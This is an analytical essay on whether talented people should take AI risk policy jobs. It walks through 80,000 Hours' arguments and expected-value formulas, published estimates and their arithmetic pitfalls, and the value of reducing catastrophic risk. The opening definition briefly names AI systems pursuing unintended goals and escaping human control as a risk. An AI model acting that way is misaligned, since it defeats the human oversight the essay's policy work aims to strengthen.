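# The Expected Value of Placing Talented People in AI Risk Policy Roles

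## The claim and the jobs it is about

An AI risk policy role is a job in government, a legislature, a think tank or an advocacy group whose holder can affect public policy on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include people using AI to make biological weapons, governments using it to entrench authoritarian rule, and AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended and escaping human control. Catastrophic risk here means the probability of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Since 2019, career advisers and philanthropic funders have urged talented people to take these jobs, arguing that one official or staffer has a small chance of changing a high-stakes decision.

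The fullest statements of the case come from 80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible. In its strongest form, the claim is that having more skilled people work directly on AI risk would lower catastrophic risk by enough that, for someone suited to the work, hardly any other career would do as much good. The argument is that the US government has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and key parts of their chip supply chain. Elected politicians and senior officials cannot master every subject they decide on, so they rely on staff, some of them quite junior. Few of those staff understand advanced AI, and fewer still work on its worst outcomes.

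That last step is much stronger than the ones before it. Someone can accept that governments need more AI expertise and still think a particular person would achieve more in a research lab, or by earning a high salary and donating much of it.

### What the jobs involve

In Congress, personal staff work for a single senator or representative and cover many subjects at once. Joel Burke, in *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, describes moving from an AI start-up into this work through TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in congressional offices. A week might include writing a hearing memo with background on the witnesses and questions for the member, meeting with a university in the district, and working on an amendment to the annual defence bill. Burke recalls spending "probably hundreds of hours" in meetings that emails could have replaced. Amendments he drafted became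 law as part of the defence bill.

Committee staff serve a legislative committee and do more of the detailed lawmaking, since bills normally have to get through a committee first. Lars Erik Schönander, whose account appears in TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows*, worked for the Senate's small business committee. He read reports on how existing programmes worked, questioned outside experts, analysed spending data for colleagues and, above all, drafted and revised legislation. A comparable AI bill is the House Science Committee's draft of 22 June 2026 (2026), which would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days from enactment to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Staff working on a draft like that spend their week on what the centre must do, which official is responsible for it and by what date.

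The executive branch employs civil servants, who mostly carry out policy and stay when presidents change, and political appointees, whom the White House chooses and who usually leave with the administration. A civil servant at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, might spend a week on the wording that determines which AI chips a rule covers and where companies may ship them. An appointee works closer to the decision and has less control over their schedule. Dean Ball spent several months in 2025 as an AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to the newsletter Statecraft, he was the organising author of the administration's AI Action Plan. He could spend a week on the plan's text until something else he handled reached the president's attention. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball describes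 the job's normal intensity as "wow-this-is-a-lot" and writes that it could jump at a moment's notice.

Technical staff can work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). According to a NIST job notice, staff design and run tests of American and foreign AI systems, maintain the testing software, work with other teams on cyber and biological threats, and brief officials. In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. A week there might begin with test runs on such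 a model and end with a memo on what it can do. Companies submit their own models voluntarily.

The American centre runs on about $15 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, while Britain spends roughly 50 times as much, adjusted for the size of its economy. Staff at the British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, do similar work. They might spend a week testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities and writing up the results for its developer and for ministers. NIST reports that the two bodies have also worked jointly. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, listed six teams at the American centre and marked all of them as not hiring.

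Outside government, think-tank analysts work out proposals and try to get them to the right official at the right moment. They might spend a typical week cutting a long technical study down to a two-page brief and then talking a few congressional aides through it. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, found that congressional staff regard these analysts as educators and trainers, but go to agency staff for deep technical knowledge before drafting a bill. Schönander worked at a think tank before he went to Congress, and felt strange recommending policies there without knowing what it was like to make one.

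Advocates push for a particular result. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed a month later. An advocate in that position spends the week explaining the bill to legislators' offices, answering critics in public and getting voters to call their representatives.

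State capitals offer versions of most of these jobs, usually with less competition. The definition used here excludes policy jobs at AI companies, although some of the same advisers recommend them.

### How the case developed

80,000 Hours set out the argument in *Working in US AI policy* (2019) and hired Niel Bowerman as its specialist on AI policy careers, to help US citizens enter them. It gave four reasons. The US government is powerful and likely to be involved in how advanced AI develops. An individual's chance of reaching an influential post is high enough to matter. The government is short of AI skills. And a government career is a decent default anyway, because it leaves other options open. 80,000 Hours drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal science and technology employees, three congressional staffers, and former advisers and researchers at AI companies.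 People in these jobs know how the work gets done, but their accounts are weaker evidence of how much it achieves, since few will volunteer that their careers made no difference. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it could not check the successes they described.

The July 2023 revision kept the argument but hedged it more. It changed the 2019 summary's "a chance" of little social impact to "a significant chance" and added "potentially" to the claim that there was room for hundreds of people. The opening sentence now mentioned catastrophic risks as well as long-term effects. The revision also advised readers to prefer a policy job at a leading AI company to one of similar seniority in Washington, at least early on.

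In August 2024, 80,000 Hours swapped the top two careers in its ranking, putting AI governance and policy first and technical safety research second. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives several reasons, including that the number of jobs had grown substantially, governments seemed more willing to act than a few years earlier, and industry had begun to lobby against safety rules. It also stresses that technical research would still be the best option for many people.

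80,000 Hours, the best-known advocate of these careers, put policy jobs first in 2024 but no longer does. Its current list, *Top career paths*, has more than twenty entries and labels a handful of them "key bottleneck", including technical governance, electoral politics and building up the AI safety field. AI policy in the US government is on the list without the label. Technical safety research also lacks it, so it is hard to read the omission as a demotion of policy work in particular.

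*AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 review that 80,000 Hours describes as a medium-depth investigation, gives the organisation's current view. The first two advantages it lists are that people already in post can use chances to change policy, which open and close quickly, and that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of it, so implementation jobs matter more than outsiders suppose. The drawbacks it lists are long hours, low job security, high turnover, many posts being open only to supporters of one party, and a higher risk of doing accidental harm than in most other governance careers. 80,000 Hours concludes that, for someone well suited, this work "may be the best way for you to have a social impact".

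The review's main illustration is the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI regulation needs thoughtful people to make it work as the threat changes. A sceptic could reply that capable people presumably worked on the opioid laws too, and the threat still changed faster than they responded.

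Others have reached similar conclusions. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks that most of the institutions advanced AI requires do not yet exist, and that the main shortage is of people willing to build them. TechCongress, which placed 123 fellows in Congress in its first ten years, says that the way to close the gap between lawmakers and technology is to give experts a part in making policy. In July 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a vacancy for a director who would recruit "exceptional public-sector talent" to put AI safety laws into effect. These sources are not fully independent, since Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours in 2024.

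The doubters include 80,000 Hours itself, which wrote in its original case that the median person in AI policy will probably have little social impact. Its article *The US AI policy landscape* repeats a remark by Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center think tank in Washington, that if the test is getting policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time". Some people reject the premise because they expect advanced AI later or think it is less dangerous.

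### Three terms

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, even though every ticket pays either £500 or nothing. 80,000 Hours can therefore predict that the typical entrant will achieve little and still recommend the career, because a few very large successes could make the average high. It used the same reasoning when it decided to concentrate on AI, calling the move a bet that might fail but was right "in expectation".

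Marginal impact is what one more person adds to a field, as opposed to the average achieved per person. Two people can get a sofa up a staircase and a third makes it easier, but a sixth mostly gets in the way. How much the first two achieved doesn't show whether a sixth would help. Someone choosing a career today would be joining the people already in a field, so the relevant measure for them is marginal impact.

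Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a role and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a lifeguard pulls out a drowning swimmer while a colleague is two strokes behind. The swimmer would almost certainly have lived without the first lifeguard, so that lifeguard's counterfactual impact is small. In a job, the next candidate on the list is like the second lifeguard. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* applies the idea when it tells readers that they would probably do better in elected office than "whoever you'd replace", which compares them with another politician rather than an empty seat.

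### What has to be true

With these terms in hand, the claim comes apart into seven assumptions.

1. The stakes are large. Advanced AI carries a real catastrophic risk, and lowering it even slightly is worth more than the good the person could do elsewhere.
2. A capable person can reach an influential post, and can do so before the important decisions are over.
3. The holder matters. Some decisions come out differently depending on who drafts the text or briefs the minister.
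4. Policy lowers the risk. 80,000 Hours adds a condition that is easy to overlook: the problem must be solvable, "but not too solvable", since effort is wasted on a hopeless problem and also on one that would have solved itself.
5. The next candidate would have achieved noticeably less.
6. The field still has room, so that one more person adds something substantial.
7. The harm that people in these posts do by mistake does not cancel the good.

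80,000 Hours drew up a similar list for its original case and thought it unlikely that all the assumptions would hold at once. Some of them are also hard to satisfy together. The most influential posts attract the strongest applicants, which makes them harder to get and narrows the gap between the person hired and the runner-up. An official with enough power to lower the risk substantially usually also has enough to raise it.

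## How the expected value is calculated

Anyone weighing up an AI risk policy role can turn these assumptions into numbers and combine them. A simple version of the sum is:

EV = a × i × r × c × V − H − O

Here *a* is the chance that the person holds an influential post when it matters, and *i* is the chance that they change a decision while there. The absolute risk reduction, *r*, is how far the probability of catastrophe falls if the decision changes, measured in percentage points rather than as a fraction of the existing risk. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point, while cutting a 1% risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The counterfactual share, *c*, is the part of that reduction that would not have happened if the next candidate had taken the job. *V* is the value of averting the catastrophe, *H* is the expected harm from the person's mistakes,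 and *O* is the opportunity cost, the good they would have done in the best job they gave up.

The formula multiplies the first four factors because each step depends on the one before it, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. Someone who never reaches the post can't change the decision, and a changed decision has no value if it leaves the risk unchanged, however senior the post. The formula then subtracts harm and opportunity cost, which must be in the same unit as V, such as lives or money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value equivalent to $10 million per life. Crowding has no separate variable, but it lowers i or c as more people join.

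### The running example

Suppose an American considering a career in Washington has a 10% chance of holding an influential post at the right time and, once there, a 5% chance of changing an important decision. The change would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and half of that reduction would not have happened without them.

| Factor | Illustration | Ten times smaller |
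|---|---|---|
| Chance of an influential post when it matters (a) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of changing a decision there (i) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Absolute risk reduction if it changes (r) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Counterfactual share (c) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Product of the four | 2.5 in a million | 2.5 in 10 billion |
| Expected lives in a population of 330 million | 825 | 0.08 |

These numbers are illustrative. 80,000 Hours once assumed the same 10% for a typical entrant's chance of reaching a senior role, and the others are round figures. The population is roughly that of the United States, and including people in other countries would raise the total.

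The estimate of 825 lives also leaves out possible harm and opportunity cost. If the official were a fifth as likely to change a decision for the worse as for the better, by the same amount, expected harm would be 165 lives and the total would drop to 660. Opportunity cost is usually estimated by comparing the career with donating money. The best charities found by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, according to *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a career calculator by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania. At $4,000 a life, saving 825 lives would cost $3.3 million. Someone who could donate $110,000 a year for thirty years would therefore do as much good as the official in the illustration, with much less uncertainty.

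If each of the four factors were ten times smaller, the expected value would fall ten-thousandfold, to about 0.08 lives, which a donor could match with $330. None of these smaller values is absurd on its own. Many sensible people would put the chance of getting an influential post at 1%, or think that a strong runner-up would have achieved 95% of the same result.

Modest changes to several estimates can therefore take the case for the career from respectable to negligible. Career statistics help somewhat to estimate a, but nobody has measured i, r or c for jobs in AI policy, and the conclusion depends on them.

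### Estimates for research careers

Most published estimates that use a formula like this concern technical research. The Pennsylvania student, who was choosing between safety research and earning money to donate, found only one earlier estimate of the value of a safety research career. It counted many more future people and gave larger figures. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* lets readers choose from several values for every input and see what the career is worth under their own opinions.

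The default assumptions are deliberately sceptical. The chance of an AI catastrophe is set at 0.75%. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrives around 2033, so someone who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before then. Each doubling of the field's cumulative effort cuts the remaining risk by 5%. A beginner does 30% of an average researcher's work for the first two years and 70% for the next two, and 30% of what they achieve would not have happened without them. A catastrophe would kill or prevent the birth of about 90 billion people, after a discount for the chance that something other than AI would have ended civilisation first.

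The result is equivalent to giving GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million a year. Over a career, that is roughly 3,400 lives saved at $4,000 each, around four times the total in the running example. This researcher lowers the risk by less than one in 10 million, but the larger population more than makes up for the small reduction.

The student concludes that someone would need to hold many sceptical beliefs at once to reject the career, such as that the risk is below 0.38%, that doubling research cuts it by less than 3%, that new researchers are highly replaceable, and that humanity would usually recover from an AI catastrophe. The student thinks holding several of these together is overconfident. This seems too quick, because the expected value is a product, so one sufficiently extreme belief is enough to reject the career. The student concedes that if today's research is useless against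 future systems, the value is near zero. The 5% reduction per doubling came from a forum comment that suggested 5–10%, and the 30% was a judgement call.

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group to which the 0.75% had been attributed, pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was actually 25%. The student could not work out where the lower figure had come from. The result is proportional to this input, so correcting it would multiply the answer by about 33. The student left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

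*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) gives an even wider range, this time without a mistake. Its low case assumes that the whole field has a 1% chance of cutting extinction risk by 1% over twenty years, and divides the benefit among 10,000 researchers. The middle case assumes a 50% chance of a 5% cut over five years, divided among 2,500. A year of one researcher's work is worth about 40 years of life in the low case and a million in the middle one. The paper leaves out a planned high case, in which the population would grow until the heat death of the universe, because the numbers became unmanageable. When a reader asked about governance and advocacy, the author had no figures for them.

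### Estimates for policy work

The clearest policy calculation is Eric Neyman's (2025) estimate, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, of the value of electing Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety bill, to the US House of Representatives. Neyman thought the risk of existential catastrophe would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise or unwise. He gave Congress 10% of the weight in those decisions, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later become, for example, a cabinet secretary. Together, these estimates imply that electing Bores would reduce the risk by 1 in 5,000.

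That assumes Bores wins, and Neyman put the probability of that at 20%. Including this probability gives 1 in 25,000, or 40 in a million, which is sixteen times the product in the running example. The calculation has no separate factor for replaceability, so the 2% has to account for what the next-best candidate would have done in the seat.

Neyman also guessed that $500,000 to $1 million could create one additional career in AI governance, through programmes that train people for jobs such as congressional staffer. The $8.5 million that would notionally take Bores from certain defeat to certain victory would therefore pay for about ten such careers. He expected those ten careers to be substantially less valuable than Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. Together these guesses imply that one extra career lowers the risk by between 2 and 20 in a million. The running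 example is near the bottom of that range, but this only weakly supports it, because the example and the range both rest on invented inputs.

A commenter on Neyman's post calculated that the donations would cost $4–5 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk. The commenter had seen $100 million used as the upper limit for a good bet, and called public calculations this thorough "vanishingly rare".

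ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has made an estimate for an entire organisation. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026) put ControlAI's chance of securing a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million a year. Two of the authors had each guessed, "mostly by gut feeling", and their answers were close. Readers objected that the article did not explain why the second figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. ControlAI changed the headline, and its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* opens with the vaguer phrase "a concrete chance". Even the original percentages give only the chance of a ban. Calculating an expected value would also require estimates of how far a ban would lower the risk and what would have happened without ControlAI.

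Other estimates count the money a role influences instead of estimating the risk. For 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, government employees described several cases in which one staffer on an appropriations committee, which decides how much agencies can spend, raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official thought an extra $100 million for excellent government programmes was worth about as much as $50 million for similar work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours compared this with the $10–20 million a year that a foundation's grant officer might influence. It acknowledged that it had little evidence on staffers' role in legislation and that more evidence could change its conclusions.

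In its original case for US AI policy, 80,000 Hours also divided the $1.2 trillion discretionary budget by the number of senior executives and political appointees, and got $142 million per person per year. It called this more of an upper bound on average influence, because the same dollars are counted for several people at different levels. Both calculations assume the person already has the job, so they leave out a. Neither estimates how much the spending would reduce catastrophic risk.

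One response is to measure something earlier in the chain. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review commissioned by the charity adviser SoGive, rates randomised trials as impossible, direct estimates of risk reduction as a "maybe", and estimates of intermediate outputs as feasible and worth recommending. lgonza and a co-author (2026) did this for ControlAI's work in Britain, where about three staff persuaded 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months to sign a statement calling for binding AI regulation. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Signatures are easy to count, and the rate of 31 per staff member per year is useful for comparing the work with other campaigns. But a parliamentarian can sign and then do nothing, so someone still has to guess how much a signature is worth.

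### Faults in the arithmetic

Even with better inputs, the product is only right if each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones came true. In practice, people often treat the factors as independent when they are correlated. For example, a staffer can fairly easily change the wording of a reporting requirement, but will hardly ever change whether companies need a licence to train powerful models, so a high i tends to go with a low r.

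Suppose half the decisions in the running example are minor, with a 9% chance of changing them and a risk reduction of 0.0001, and the other half are major, with a 1% chance and a reduction of 0.0019. The averages are still 5% and 0.001, but the expected number of lives saved falls from 825 to about 230. Correlation can also raise the total. After an AI disaster, politicians might be more willing both to take advice and to take drastic action. Pairing the 9% chance with the larger reduction gives about 1,420 lives from the same averages.

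One of ControlAI's authors estimated the chance of passing each barrier, assuming the campaign had passed the one before, but abandoned the formal calculation out of worry that the answer tends to shrink arbitrarily as people add more barriers. The worry is reasonable, because someone reluctant to put any step above 80% will give a plan a 33% chance if they divide it into five steps and an 11% chance if they divide it into ten. The exercise still lowered the author's final guess a little.

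Another mistake is to multiply best guesses when the inputs are ranges. If someone's best guess for r is 0.001, but they think 0.0001 and 0.01 are just as likely, the average is 0.0037, or 3.7 times the best guess. If i is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.05 or 0.5, its average is also 3.7 times the best guess. Using both ranges, and assuming they are independent, the running example comes to about 11,300 expected lives instead of 825. Four-fifths of that comes from the one-in-nine chance that both factors are at the top of their ranges. Using distributions is correct, but it makes the answer depend most on the values with the least evidence.

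To check Neyman's work, Michael Dickens rebuilt the election part of the model in *Epistemic spot check* (2025), replacing most of the single figures with ranges. Neyman had given a range for the cost of raising Bores's chances by one percentage point, with a high end about four times the low end, and even odds that the true cost lay inside it. The high end of Dickens's equivalent range was eleven times the low end, mainly because nobody knows very precisely what it costs to win a vote. The range was this wide even though elections are the well-studied part of the model, with turnout records and research on campaign spending. Dickens left for later how a representative affects legislation and how legislation affects the risk.

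Finally, the option that scores highest in a comparison is likely to have been overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose five careers would each save 825 lives, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 400 or 1,250. The chance that at least one estimate is high is 31 in 32, so someone who picks the top scorer will almost always expect about 50% more than they get, even though no individual estimate was biased. AI policy is much harder to estimate than malaria nets, which makes the problem worse, because the options with the largest errors are the most likely to rank first by luck.

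Neyman called Bores one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered, and thought it two or three times better than the next best political one. 80,000 Hours noted that its estimates of the money moved by committee staffers were the largest it had come across outside other government careers. Both may be right about the ranking, but they should expect the true values to be lower than their estimates because they picked out the highest ones. The usual remedy is to adjust every estimate towards what is typical for its kind, with the largest adjustments for the most speculative estimates, though how much to adjust is another judgement call.

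### The average and the typical career

Expected value is an average, and few people in this field have an impact close to it. In the running example, 1 entrant in 10 reaches an influential post and 1 in 200 changes a decision. If c, the chance that the next candidate would not have made the same change, is 0.5, only 1 entrant in 400 makes a difference. That person accounts for 330,000 expected lives and the other 399 for none, so the average is 825 per entrant and the median is zero.

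Even the person who succeeds will probably never know whether their decision made a difference. It lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so in 999 cases out of 1,000 the outcome would have been the same without it.

A median of zero fits what 80,000 Hours expects of these careers. It says that to have an outsized effect, someone has to be in the right place at the right time, with the relevant expertise and the foresight to act well, and that it is hard to predict who will be. It warns that the path may not suit people who would lose motivation knowing that their impact will probably be very small. Output is also uneven in ordinary research, though much less so. The Pennsylvania student's figure for beginners comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output.

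Even a funder who supports hundreds of people can't count on getting the average result. If 400 people each have a 1 in 400 chance of success, there is still a 37% chance that none of them succeeds. This figure is correct only if their chances are independent, but they share some risks. If AI turns out to be safe anyway, or if the policies they all favour don't work, they all fail, and hiring more people won't help. Whether it makes sense to bet a career on odds like these depends partly on how to treat long shots in general.

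### Why estimate at all

*Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* (2025) is an online discussion of why no one evaluates AI safety charities as GiveWell does health charities. One contributor thought rough estimates were underrated and wanted people to put more work into quantifying their beliefs. The same contributor acknowledged that anyone making such an estimate would have to make up some of the inputs, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the result.

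Defenders of these calculations argue that people who don't write down an estimate still rely on one, which has the same weaknesses and is harder to correct. Someone who chooses a policy job over a research job, for example, has already made some judgement about the odds. Neyman stated his factors so that readers could substitute their own, and the Samotsvety member could correct the 0.75% only because the student had published it.

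The critics of ControlAI's headline also had a point, because a precise percentage can make a hunch look like a finding, particularly in a request for money. One of them wanted to see a record of accurate forecasts, for instance in the organisation's annual reports, before taking the number seriously. Another contributor to the GiveWell discussion suggested the more modest approach of stating the worldview first, then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if it is true.

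The calculation is most useful when the options share the uncertain factors. Someone choosing between a committee job and a think-tank job, both aimed at the same AI bill, can largely ignore r and V, because they are the same for both jobs, and concentrate on which job gives them the better chance of affecting the text. Comparing either job with a lifetime of donations to malaria charities would require estimates of r and V.

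## What a small cut in catastrophic risk is worth

V, the value of averting a catastrophe, depends mostly on whose lives count. Counting everyone who would ever have been born, instead of only the citizens now alive, can make V hundreds of thousands of times larger.

### Putting a price on a life

Governments usually count living citizens and value their lives using the value of a statistical life. This is the total a large group would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death that add up to one death averted. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer would die. Economists ask people what they would pay, or infer it from their choices. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance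 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current values took effect in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

At about $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of losing all 330 million Americans is worth $3.3 billion, because it saves 330 lives in expectation. The 825 lives in the running example are worth $8.25 billion.

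At $10 million each, the official's 825 lives are worth $8.25 billion, which is 2,500 times the $3.3 million a donor would need to save as many. The figures differ so much because the value of a statistical life measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, while the donor's figure measures what it costs a charity to save someone. The higher figure is useful for deciding whether a government should fund something, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a policy career over donating, because the same $10 million value applies to each life the donor saves.

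### The case from people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from published guesses, including a 10% risk from AI over the next hundred years, they estimate the combined risk at 17% or more per century, or about 1.85% per decade. This gives an American about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

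Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the main official value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

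Most of these assumptions make the conclusion harder to reach, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a reader whose guess is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 points, would reject it. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, more than nine-tenths is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The argument shows that ordinary government accounting can justify spending to prevent catastrophes, but it is much weaker evidence of what money spent on AI would achieve.

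Government accounting can also change. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency said its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence".

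Jones, an economist at Stanford, deals with AI alone. In his model a typical person divides their income between consumption and lowering a one-off risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. The starting assumptions are as follows:

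- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- No amount of spending could remove more than half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges, such as 0–2% for the risk. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of the runs, and the best level averaged 8.1%. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, roughly 19,000 times the budget of the government's centre for testing AI models.

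In 33.1% of the runs, the right amount to spend was zero. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of the lives at stake from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. The starting assumptions give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, or spending that is one-fifth as effective, brings the product below 1.

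The 65.1% is a share of the combinations that Jones chose to include, not the probability that the spending is worthwhile. He draws effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99%, which assumes that spending usually reduces risk by a fair amount. A sceptic would dispute that assumption. His work and Shulman and Thornley's make it hard to argue that V is too small to matter, even counting only people alive today, but neither measures r, the absolute risk reduction from changing a decision.

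### Counting people not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future human lives. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, 130 trillion more people would be born. Settling other planets would add many more. The table applies the running example's risk reduction of 2.5 in a million to four populations.

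| Who counts | People | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | 330 million | 825 |
| Everyone alive today | 8.2 billion | 20,500 |
| People born over five centuries | 65 billion | 162,500 |
| People born over a million years | 130 trillion | 325 million |

The bottom row is for people who believe that humanity will probably last that long, that those lives will be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject the last belief. They think it matters a great deal to improve people's lives, but much less, or not at all, to add more people whose lives would be good.

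Shulman and Thornley have a different objection, which is that the argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule cuts in risk. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the distant future to ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and argue that this would lower existential risk by almost as much. Jones allows for a little concern for the future by adding one later generation the size of the present population, which raises the share of runs in which spending 1% of GDP is justified from 65.1% to 84.2%.

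The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of the number itself in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century has the same value, w, and the same risk of extinction, q. If humanity survives the present century, it will last 1/q centuries on average, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by r is therefore worth r × w/q. Averting a catastrophe saves an average of five centuries if the risk is 20% per century, as in the third row of the table, and 10,000 centuries if it is 0.01%.

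This is awkward for people who think the danger is great, because removing all of this century's risk is worth the same however high that risk is. Removing it lowers the risk by q, so the benefit is q × w/q = w, or one century's worth of value. A catastrophe is more likely when the risk is higher, but preventing it gains less because another will probably follow soon.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, the risk might fall to almost nothing and stay there, and the million-year row would then be right. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the enormous value, but thinks the reasons given for expecting it, such as economic growth and settling space, are weak. The risk would have to fall soon and very far, then stay low for an extremely long time.

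Even if a safe million years is unlikely, the possibility can determine the decision because so many lives are at stake. Someone who gives it only a 1% chance still gets 3.25 million expected lives from it, twenty times the five-century figure.

### The objection to long shots

Many people find that suspicious, and philosophers have turned the suspicion into an argument. If one should choose the option with the highest expected value, and there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, then for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This means that someone should hand over their savings to a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic, provided the victim gives the promise more than a zero chance and the stranger is willing to keep raising the number. Handing over the money would be absurd, so at least one of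 the two assumptions must be wrong.

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), accepts the conclusion instead. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving a million. The gamble looks better. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people looks better still, and so on. If each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.999, it falls to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 steps, and more steps can make it arbitrarily small. To avoid the conclusion, one must either say that at some step a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the number of lives saved, or deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Wilkinson thinks both are harder to believe than the conclusion.

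In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton favors treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He argues that someone who never does so can end up destitute by taking a series of gambles that almost certainly fail. But the threshold is hard to set. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the day, a risk such men ignore. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Applying any threshold also depends on how the possibilities are described, because any likely event can be split into versions so specific that each falls below it.

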